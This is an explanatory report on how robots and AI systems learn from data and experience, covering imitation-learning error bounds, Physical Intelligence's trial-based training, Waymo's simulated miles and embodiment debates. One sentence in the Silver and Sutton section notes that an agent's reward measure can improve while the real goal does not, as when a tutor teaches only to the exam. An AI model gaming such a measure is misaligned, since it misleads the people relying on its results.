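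Generalist also lists long runs without human help, such as 1,800 packed blocks, over 200 folded boxes, 100 packed phones and 86 folded T-shirts. The shorter runs are weaker evidence than they look, because a robot that succeeds 97% of the time would pack 100 phones in a row about once in every 20 tries. The company also doesn't give the number of trials behind its percentages. In a factory, a robot with a 97% success rate would drop about three phones in every hundred, compared with one at 99%.

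The result is still impressive. If the company's figures are right, the base model had never controlled a robot before that single hour, so it had to learn to control the robot and do the job at the same time. The improvement from 19% to 99% is far too large to be luck, though the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the data and how much from the other changes. The result would be more convincing if someone outside the company chose the tasks and counted the failures.

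### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that could attempt a new task after a single example. GEN-1.5 chooses each movement using the last 30 seconds of video and sensor readings. The researchers put a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, usually one that a person had recorded with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot continued from there without any change to the network's settings. Language models do something similar when a user shows them one question with its answer and then asks another.

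Across ten short tasks, including opening jars, pulling zips and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. When the company instead adjusted the network ten times, using five minutes of demonstrations for each task, success rose to 83%. Those adjustments changed the network's settings by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. That seems right, because the single demonstration followed eight months of training on other people's movements, so the robot was not learning from scratch.

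The result is relevant to replacing lived experience because the examples don't have to be recorded on the real robot. In some cases, a demonstration recorded in a physics simulator also worked on the real robot, although the pretraining had included no simulation. In others, the robot copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. Generalist doesn't say how often either worked.

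It is hard to show that a task is new to a model with this much training. After a few demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it in. Generalist searched the descriptions of 1.9 million scenes from its training data and found nothing very similar, but the search would have missed anything the descriptions left out.

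The same question applies to π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence, which also made π0.5. The company showed π0.7 folding shirts on a robot for which the model had no folding data. That would be a real success in transferring a skill between bodies, though the skill itself came from other robots. Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 try an air fryer, with and without a person coaching it through the steps. People have disputed how new that task was, because parts of it may have appeared in the model's training data. Coaching also changes what the test measures, because the person supplies the plan and the robot has to match each instruction to a movement. Without coaching, the robot needs its own plan, which depends on information about what an air fryer is for.

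Even specialists find filmed demonstrations hard to judge. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics". The article also mentions a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, but that speed is little indication of whether the robot could fold a shirt.

### A hundred thousand years of reading

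Engineer Ken Goldberg argued in an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, that the field still has far too little data. Van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable. LeCun's estimate is similar, at 170,000 years of reading eight hours a day.

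On the same scale, the half a million hours Generalist claims for GEN-1 is 57 years of continuous activity, or 171 years at eight hours a day. The gap is therefore a factor of about 600 if the imaginary reader also works eight hours a day, and about 1,750 if the reader never stops. It would be much wider for teleoperation data alone. As Domae's group explains, Goldberg's complaint is specifically about teleoperation data, because the internet has no large supply of camera images paired with the commands that moved a robot.

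The comparison is roughly right about how scarce robot data is, but it is a much weaker estimate of how much data robots need. How fast people read has no bearing on how much a network learns from a sentence or a second of movement, and no one knows whether a robot needs as many hours of movement as a chatbot needs of text. People learn to talk without 100,000 years of reading, and they learn to carry tea within a few years. Many robot models, including MolmoBot, also start from networks already trained on some of that text.

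The more important disagreement is over what counts as robot data, because the time needed to close the gap depends on it. If only commands from real robots count, the gap is enormous and shrinks only as fast as companies can buy robots and pay operators. If recordings of a person using a hand-held gripper also count, companies can collect data without robots. The results from Xiaomi and Generalist suggest that these recordings are quite useful, though an hour of them is not equivalent to an hour of robot data, and both companies still needed some data from the robot itself.

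Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they have learned everything. Engineers can already calculate an arm's path, measure an object's position and control how hard a gripper presses without a vast collection of examples. He argues that they should combine these methods with learning until a robot is reliable enough for someone to buy. It can then collect data while it works. This would get around the problem that robots need data to become useful but have to be useful before there are enough of them to produce it. Goldberg has a stake in the argument, since he works with the robot company Ambi Robotics as well as the University of California, Berkeley. A company that sells models trained on half a million hours of data also has a stake in it.

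Alongside the editorial, *Science Robotics* published a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Its authors included roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, according to The Robot Report. One side would collect more data and train humanoid robots much as chatbots were trained. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect this approach to produce robot surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. The other side would use conventional engineering to program robots for real jobs. Domae's group thinks the debate left the roles of data, models and engineering unsettled.

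Later developments give both sides some support. Three months after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist announced 270,000 hours of data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", and GEN-1's results support that optimism more than Goldberg's warning would suggest. But having more data than any other company doesn't settle the matter if the tasks Generalist has mastered are limited to handling boxes, phones and vacuum cleaners. In January, Goldberg still held in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) that robots have only a small fraction of the interaction data they need, especially for dexterous work.

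The peg experiments support his view on precise tasks, where adding a wrist camera achieved what thousands more demonstrations could not. Recordings seem more useful for tidying an unfamiliar living room, where no engineer could list every object and position in advance. A robot that carries tea needs both approaches, because every kitchen is different and an error of a few millimetres can spill the tea.

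## Robots and vehicles that learn from their own trials

Robots that start work early, as Goldberg proposes, would produce examples of their own mistakes, which recordings of skilled people lack. A policy trained only on good demonstrations needs these examples because it tends to drift into situations its teacher never encountered. For example, if a robot tilts a cup of tea further than people do, its camera shows something unlike the training data, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

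### How copying errors build up

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from its teacher with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher met. The task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi_E)$ is the teacher's, then

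$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$

A longer task both gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to disrupt.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for a case in which mistakes really do spread like this. It fits a robot that puts red and blue cups on a shelf alternately, choosing each colour by looking at the last cup. After one wrong choice, every later cup is out of place until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. The expected number of misplaced cups is

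$\dfrac{T}{2} - \dfrac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \dfrac{1}{2}$

If the robot chooses wrongly once in a hundred times, this gives:

| Steps | Mistakes that don't spread ($T\epsilon$) | Alternating cups | Worst-case limit ($T^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

A row ten times as long has about 55 times as many misplaced cups.

A policy does much better if its error rate is just as low in the situations its own actions lead to. The extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of one step, $u$ is 1, and with an error rate of 1% the extra cost is at most 0.1 over 10 steps and 1 over 100.

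Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy attempts the task, and a teacher says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The policy then trains on these answers together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. People can't easily say how far each of a robot's joints should have turned, so in a common variant a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when something goes wrong.

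Correction helps little when a mistake can't be undone. If dropping the cup ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is again quadratic in $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no method avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher while learning.

Robots may be worse off still, because they choose how far to move, not just which of a few buttons to press. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which a small error grows by a sixteenth at every step, up to a ceiling. The error becomes about 1.6 times as large over 10 steps and about 380 times as large over 100. This is also a worst case, and many real tasks are more forgiving, such as the one where the mug slides into a corner and stays there.

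Engineers often reduce the problem by having the policy make fewer decisions. A robot can carry out several movements each time it consults its policy, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains. If it makes ten movements at a time, a task of 100 movements takes only ten decisions. But if a cup slips during the third movement, the robot won't react until after the tenth.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

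Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a robot foundation model on real robots' own attempts. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of the particular job. After that, the company repeated the following steps:

1. Two robot arms attempt the job, for instance folding a shirt.
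2. A person marks the whole attempt as a success or a failure.
3. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, or to show it how to recover.
4. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how much longer the job will take from any given moment. The policy then trains on the same attempts, with each movement labelled as better or worse than expected.
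5. The robots try again with the new policy.

The fourth step has to work out which movements deserve the credit, because a job may last ten minutes and get only one mark. The reward is −1 for every time step until the job is finished, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose the second network expects a shirt to take another 300 steps. Fifty steps later, it expects another 200. The robot has used 50 steps to make 100 steps' worth of progress, so its movements score

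$-50 - 200 + 300 = +50$

If the robot fumbles the sleeve and the estimate only falls to 290, its movements score −40. The policy learns from both good and bad movements, each labeled as good or bad. An operator's corrections are always labeled good. When the robot works, the software prompts the policy to produce good movements.

On espresso and on a varied pile of laundry, adding the robots' own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. At least for espresso, the gain in output came mostly from speed. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the earlier one must have succeeded around 80% of the time, and a rise from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth to the output. Operators' demonstrations would not have taught that speed well, since people move slowly when they steer robots.

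The company reports how much practice three of the jobs took:

| Job | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more completed per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many completed per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The robots' work on boxes got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. The T-shirt results are the clearest evidence that the robots learned from their own trials, because nobody showed them how to correct their mistakes. The learning method also mattered. When Amin and colleagues applied two other reinforcement learning methods to the same shirt-folding data, neither came close to the same output.

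The company ran these tests itself, on jobs it chose. It also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, which suggests that the policies can work for longer than a short demonstration.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its newer models to other robot makers. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes a similar cycle of demonstrating, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this and got its robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. The announcement gives no success rates. Here too, people learn from the failures first, then respond by giving the robot new demonstrations.

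### What a real trial costs

Each round of box assembly involved 960 attempts of up to ten minutes, or as much as 160 hours of robot time. A company with several robots can manage that, but it is far less than the 13,000 years of simulated practice behind OpenAI's cube-turning hand. A method that needs that much practice is impractical on real robots, so learning from real trials depends on starting with a policy that is already fairly good.

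Real-world trials also need people to crumple the shirt again, supply flat cardboard and clean up the coffee, whereas a simulator resets itself. Motors and grippers wear out. A policy that explores freely may hit a person or break the machine, so Physical Intelligence's robots explored very little, mainly through natural variation in their movements and operators' corrections.

People also have to score real attempts. Physical Intelligence had them judge several aspects of quality and combined their judgments into one score. The collar experiment shows how much this score matters. The earlier policy often left the collar facing down, which might pass for a folded shirt, but the robot learned to avoid this once the test counted it as a failure. A household robot would need someone to notice and score many such details.

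### Experience without a robot

Real trials are expensive for robots, so software may be a better place to begin. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton predict that AI will learn mainly from data it generates by acting, and that this data will eventually far exceed what people have produced.

Agents would have long streams of experience. An agent that helps someone learn a language could follow their progress for years and include a dull week of grammar to make them more fluent later.

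The agents Silver and Sutton describe would act on and observe the world through more than conversation. Such an agent could run code and see what happens, operate a computer through its ordinary screen and mouse, or point a telescope by remote control, all without a body of its own.

Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results, energy use or a person's resting heart rate. But a measure can improve without the thing it stands for improving, as when a tutor teaches only what is on the exam. Silver and Sutton suggest using the user's satisfaction to adjust which measures count and how much. That would help with failures the user notices, but the user may miss some.

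Finally, agents would plan using what they had learned about the effects of their actions. A health assistant might predict how someone's sleep would change if it recommended a gym instead of a podcast, and correct the prediction afterwards. This is meant to free AI from the limits of human thinking. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and no amount of further reasoning in that style would have produced Newton's mechanics, because that required people to make predictions and check them.

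π∗0.6 fits this description only in part. Its actions are real, and people judge the folded shirt after the robot has folded it. But its experience consists of separate attempts with a reset after each, and the policy doesn't plan by predicting the effects of its movements. A coding agent that works on the same program for a month, and learns from which changes break it, would have more of what Silver and Sutton want than a robot that folds shirts.

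They also acknowledge that learning by trial and error has fallen short of expectations before. It produced superhuman players of Go and chess, but those successes didn't carry over to open-ended problems where nobody can write down a precise reward. Their case depends on the hope that agents which can already read, write and use computers will do better.

### The big world argument

Sutton took a harder line in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and Javed, his former student. He called the use of synthetic data to get past the limits of human writing "a big mistake". The two base this on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, not least because it contains many other agents. A simulator can't reproduce what another person is thinking, or how the motors of one particular robot have worn.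 An agent's knowledge will therefore be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

Javed added that synthetic data depends on human expertise. To train a drone to find its way by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, while a drone that practised could find out for itself. He made a similar point about copying. If he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, because his mouth is shaped differently. He has to discover for himself which movements work, and a robot with an unfamiliar gripper has to do much the same.

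When the interviewers pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and correct them each time the cars fell short on the road. He and Sutton accept simulation in principle, but they think an agent should learn its own model of the world and practise in that, since it can then correct the model whenever a prediction fails. Amigo and colleagues did something similar with the humanoid whose model predicted that a box would jump into its hand, though people organised each round of corrections.

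Calling simulated data in general "a big mistake" seems too strong. MolmoBot learned to pick up real objects without any real robot data, and a robot can learn to grip in a simulator that doesn't include anyone's thoughts. The argument is more convincing about what happens after training. No simulator will contain a particular family's kitchen, with its sticking drawer and chipped cups, and a robot that stops learning when it leaves the factory can't adapt to them.

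The interviewers also objected that people get ten thousand years of accumulated knowledge from school, far faster than they could through their own experience. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture and said that any amount of initial training on human data was fine, but he complained that the models stop learning afterwards. The robot results support using human data for initial training. Amin and colleagues say their limited exploration is reasonable only because imitation had already taught the robot sensible actions.

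### Keeping what a robot learns

Continual learning means going on learning from new experience without losing what one already knows. Neural networks are bad at this. In ordinary training, each setting $w_i$ changes according to

$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$

where the fraction measures how the error $L$ changes with that setting, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a robot trains on one new cup in this way, the settings that reduce its error on that cup may be the same ones it uses for plates, and it gets worse at plates.

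The usual remedy is to mix old and new data and train in large batches. π∗0.6 goes further by starting each round again from the original pretrained model and using all the data collected for the job. Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. This approach also means that the robot learns only when engineers retrain it, not while it works.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this kind of forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every setting its own learned step size, $\alpha_i$, so that new examples barely change the settings that old skills depend on. He would also keep adding small groups of settings with random starting values, because a network that has trained for a long time runs short of fresh settings for new skills. He and Javed have a stake in the claim, having founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas. They expect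 to need a couple of years to build such a system. Javed takes the human brain as his model. People who lose their sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, avoid the problem by leaving the network unchanged. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to plan and a set of existing programs to move the robot. It writes a reusable skill from a few demonstrations, such as picking up the requested container, and records when the skill applies and how to test whether it worked. Skills that pass a check go into a library, and notes on failures and repairs go into a separate memory. Adding a skill can't damage the others, and a person can inspect or replace each one.

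The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Jiang and colleagues also used. Another recent method did equally well, so LIBERO no longer separates the best systems. The system averaged 92.4% on a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions.

Those scores show that the system can do the tasks, and much smaller experiments tested whether it keeps what it learns. After three demonstrations, it stored two skills that solved all three test situations, and solved them again after the researchers saved and reloaded the skill library. In another test, the system failed all six attempts with six skills in its library, then succeeded in four of six after gaining two more. If the extra skills had made no difference, all four successes would have fallen in the second six attempts about 3% of the time.

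These tests took place in simulation, so they don't show that robots working in homes or factories keep what they learn. Nie and colleagues also propose a scaling law in which future errors fall as useful experience accumulates, but it remains a hypothesis. A library of this kind can store the order in which to pick up a cup and put it down, but if none of the programs that move the fingers can respond to a slipping cup, adding a written skill won't enable them to. Sutton's proposal, if it works, would instead change the network that controls the fingers.

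### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Self-driving cars have combined real and simulated experience for longer and on a larger scale than any household robot. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the company's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles, though the period is unclear.

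Waymo needs simulation mainly because dangerous events are rare. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred only about three times in all of Waymo's real driving, too few to train on or to check whether a software update has helped.

Waymo simulates such events with other vehicles that react to its software, because vehicles in a replayed recording can't. Suppose a recording shows a car cutting across three lanes, and the new software brakes earlier than the original car did. The traffic behind will carry on as recorded and may pass straight through the braking car. Simulations with reacting vehicles let Waymo train the software by trial and error as well as test it. A separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving, including uncomfortable braking, in both the simulated and the real miles, so that the driving software isn't used to evaluate its own driving.

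In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model for this purpose, built on DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates simulated camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A simulation can start from a real event and then continue differently. The model can also produce a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo describes such situations as "never directly observed by our fleet". Waymo therefore has no recordings of its own to check these simulations against.

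On city streets, the combination seems to work well. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles. Clubic notes that their study also found 4% more crashes of all kinds in Austin. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from better brakes and sensors. The effect of simulation also can't be isolated from these figures, because Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and a separate system that checks each planned path against physical limits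 and traffic laws.

Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. The company began carrying passengers on them in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it suspended the service because of problems around construction sites, made changes, and brought it back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. It says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

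A lane closed for roadworks is much more ordinary than an elephant, and Waymo had known about the problem since May. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether its simulator lacked closures like the one near Burlingame, or included them but made them too easy. Either way, the fault remained after billions of simulated miles and a round of repairs, and it showed up within months of real driving. Waymo also still relies on remote staff in ordinary service, who can step in when a car gets into difficulty.

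This is close to what Javed describes, where engineers learn from the road what their simulator got wrong and then have to fix it. That doesn't mean each car should learn from its own trials instead. A robot can practise with a paper cup until it learns how hard it can squeeze, but a car that learned about construction zones this way would have to drive into some of them and might hit people working there.

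## Whether the lack of bodily experience delays or blocks general AI

Waymo's cars may have trouble with roadworks because they have met too few construction sites, in which case more miles will fix the problem, or because their way of learning leaves out something that no amount of driving would teach them. People disagree similarly about general AI, meaning a system that could do most of the work people do. Some expect the lack of bodily experience to delay it, while others think it will never arrive without a body.

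### Delay, block and three targets

A lack of experience delays AI if some finite amount of it, which somebody could actually obtain, would bring a system up to the target. It blocks AI if performance levels off below the target whatever anyone adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's chance of spilling a cup of tea falls with training according to

$F(D) = E + \dfrac{0.4}{\sqrt{D}}$

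where $D$ is the training data in thousands of hours and $E$ is the share of spills that no amount of data would remove.

| Training data | Spills if $E$ is 0 | Spills if $E$ is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| 100,000 hours | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 1.6 million hours | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 160 million hours | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If the target is one spill in a hundred cups, the robot in the middle column reaches it after 1.6 million hours and the other one never does. After 10,000 hours, their results look almost the same. Real engineers have only their own robot's results, so they can't confidently estimate $E$ from the early part of the curve.

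In the peg-in-hole experiments, policies hit a limit that more demonstrations could not overcome, but a different style of demonstration moved it. A limit on one method may therefore only delay engineers who can change the method. An argument that general AI is permanently blocked would have to cover every method.

The answer may also depend on the kind of work. Non-physical work is anything a person can do at a computer, such as accounting. It includes AI research, which deserves separate attention because automating it could speed up progress on everything else. Physical work includes nursing, plumbing and carrying tea. The monograph *Physical AI* distinguishes physical from digital AI in this way and treats "Physical AGI" as a separate goal.

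Some researchers think AI needs a body to become truly intelligent. Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?* calls this the embodiment hypothesis and quotes Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, who holds that AI without a physical embodiment "can never be truly intelligent" because understanding the world requires acting on it and observing what happens. But Meta also built Habitat, a simulator of homes and offices, because an untrained AI in a real robot would break things. If AI can learn much of what it needs by practicing with a simulated body, then it needs interaction, and a physical body is only one way to get it.

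### Practice that helps with other questions

If bodily experience matters to intelligence in general, training a model on it should improve the model's other abilities too. A few experiments have tested this with models small enough to retrain with little compute.

Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SIMS-V*, filmed tours of simulated homes. The simulator stores the position of every object, so a program could write questions with exact answers, such as how far the sofa is from the fridge or which of several objects appeared first. Brown's group trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that answers questions about video, on 25,000 of these questions and then tested it on real footage:

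| Score on real images and video | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions about rooms | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| The same, with fewer questions that a model can answer without looking | 30.7 | 38.4 |
| Questions a household robot might face | 34.6 | 43.2 |
| General questions about video | 63.3 | 63.1 |

The original model was hardly using the video for the spatial questions, since always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.0. After training, it did much better at judging distances and the order in which objects appeared, but slightly worse at counting objects and estimating their size. A second model of the same size also gained 5.4 points on the spatial questions, but its score on the robot-style questions barely changed. Both models learned from recordings of a simulated world without taking any actions, so the experiment is stronger evidence for training on simulated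 data than for learning by acting.

Real robots provide information that no film contains. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) turned 176,000 recordings of remotely controlled robots into 684,710 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a grasp is stable. The answers came from the robots' own sensors, which recorded the opening of the gripper and, where available, the force on it. Training an open model on these questions improved most of its spatial and interaction abilities, with gains of up to 50% in some categories. The model had plenty of room to improve, since one version of it got only 21.6% of the five-choice questions right before training, when guessing would get about 20%. Goldberg is a co-author, so he evidently sees a use for robot data beyond controlling robots. But questions about grippers are close to what the robots recorded, and progress on them doesn't show that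 a model reasons better about anything else.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, tested whether training on games improves a model's performance on less similar tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, it had to name the best and worst next moves on a ten-by-ten grid. In the other game, it had to work out how far an object had turned between two pictures. The training included no mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model's average score on mathematics questions with pictures rose from 47.7 to 50.6, and on geometry from 44.8 to 57.1. Its general visual ability stayed about the same.

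The researchers then varied the Snake training to find out what had made the difference:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Copying correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Trial and error with random marking | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| Trial and error, board described in words | 48.5 | 50.3 | 59.6 |
| Trial and error, words and pictures | 49.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 |

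The average includes a third test, on scenes made of simple blocks, where the gain was largest. Marking moves at random brought almost no improvement, so the gain did not come just from getting used to the format. Training the model to copy correct answers made it worse at mathematics, while trial and error on the same positions made it slightly better. This fits Silver and Sutton's emphasis on learning from consequences. The results give a body no special role, because describing the board in words produced about four fifths of the average gain. The consequences were also minimal, because the program marked each move immediately and the model never had to continue from a bad one.

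### Robot training that damages language

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had an agent pursue goals and explore at random in a simulated household, then trained language models on records of what it did. They took care to preserve the models' general language ability, and later work on robots suggests that losing it is a real risk.

Most robot foundation models begin as vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Engineers then retrain them on recorded movements. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured how this retraining affected one such model, Qwen3-VL. On POPE, a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture, the model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general data did not prevent the decline.

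POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects such as cups.

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, found that much of the damage is avoidable. They compared the vision-language model PaliGemma with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence built from it, and then combined the two. If $\theta_{\text{before}}$ stands for PaliGemma's settings, their combined model is

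$\theta = \theta_{\text{before}} + \displaystyle\sum_k \alpha_k \Delta_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$

Here each $\Delta_k$ is one part of the change that robot training made to the settings. A short training process chooses each $\alpha_k$, which sets how much of that part to keep. A value of 1 keeps all of it, and 0 discards it.

| | PaliGemma | π0.5 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary pictures | 53.8 | 8.2 | 48.7 |
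| Robot scenes: state of objects | 44.4 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| Robot scenes: spatial questions | 21.7 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Simulated robot tasks, average success | 0% | 91% | 90% |

The combined model controlled a simulated robot about as well as π0.5 and answered questions nearly as well as PaliGemma. But when Aissi's group simply averaged PaliGemma with π0-FAST, another robot model built from PaliGemma, the resulting model failed every robot task.

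The middle rows are more relevant to whether a body helps. π0.5 had learned from a large amount of real robot data, yet it answered questions about robot scenes far worse than PaliGemma. Even the combined model scored below PaliGemma. Learning to move objects evidently did not make either model better at saying where objects were.

The recovery doesn't prove that π0.5 still had the missing knowledge, since the combined model could have gotten it from PaliGemma's settings. There is better evidence that models retain robot skills they seem to have lost. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when learning a new task seems to erase an earlier one, a little retraining often restores it.

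Other researchers try to prevent the damage. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between robot data and the text and images a model was trained on earlier. The paper's method describes the robot's movements in language and adjusts the model only slightly. The model kept its general abilities in over 800 real-robot trials and on a large set of picture questions. In *GEAR-VLA* (2026), a model kept its general understanding when it learned to answer questions about space and movement before it learned to move, while the reverse order caused forgetting.

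DeepMind found it "crucial" to mix ordinary training data with gameplay when it turned a Gemini model into SIMA 2, according to *SIMA 2* (2025). It is unclear why mixing worked there but failed for Yu and colleagues. One likely reason is that SIMA 2 produces its key presses and mouse movements as text, which makes acting and talking more similar tasks, while steering a robot arm smoothly requires a different kind of output. *VLM4VLA* (2026) also found a clear gap between what vision-language models learn and what low-level robot control needs, partly in how the models process images.

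None of these experiments showed that moving a body makes a model more intelligent in general. Practice helps a model answer questions close to what it practised, and careless robot training harms the model. But nobody has trained a leading model on anything like a childhood of bodily experience, so that much experience might still have a larger effect.

### What systems without bodies can do

Results from 2026 make it hard to argue that demanding intellectual work requires a body. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best AI system scored about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. In October, OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results, many with computer-checkable proofs (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths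 papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to learning from experience. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game. Astra can evidently learn a good deal by acting, even without a body.

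These achievements are little evidence of physical skill because the tests leave out most of what makes it difficult. The same move in a game has the same effect every time, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A slipping cup keeps moving, and its motion depends on friction that no camera can measure directly. In mathematics, a proof's validity doesn't depend on who writes it or how they physically write it.

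Robots were much less reliable in the same year. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang quotes Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics, who puts the success rate for folding T-shirts at around 70% or 80%. He says factory robots complete their tasks 99.9% of the time, but in controlled surroundings. AI was therefore much better at helping mathematicians than at doing laundry, much as Moravec would have predicted.

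### How long collecting the data would take

If physical work needs far more data, the length of the delay depends partly on how fast people can collect it. Suppose they collect $r$ hours a year now, and the rate grows continuously at a rate $g$. After $\tau$ years, the rate is $re^{g\tau}$. Adding up everything collected between now and time $t$, and setting the total equal to the $D$ hours needed, gives

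$D = \dfrac{r\,(e^{gt} - 1)}{g} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \dfrac{\ln(1 + gD/r)}{g}$

With no growth, the answer is simply $D/r$.

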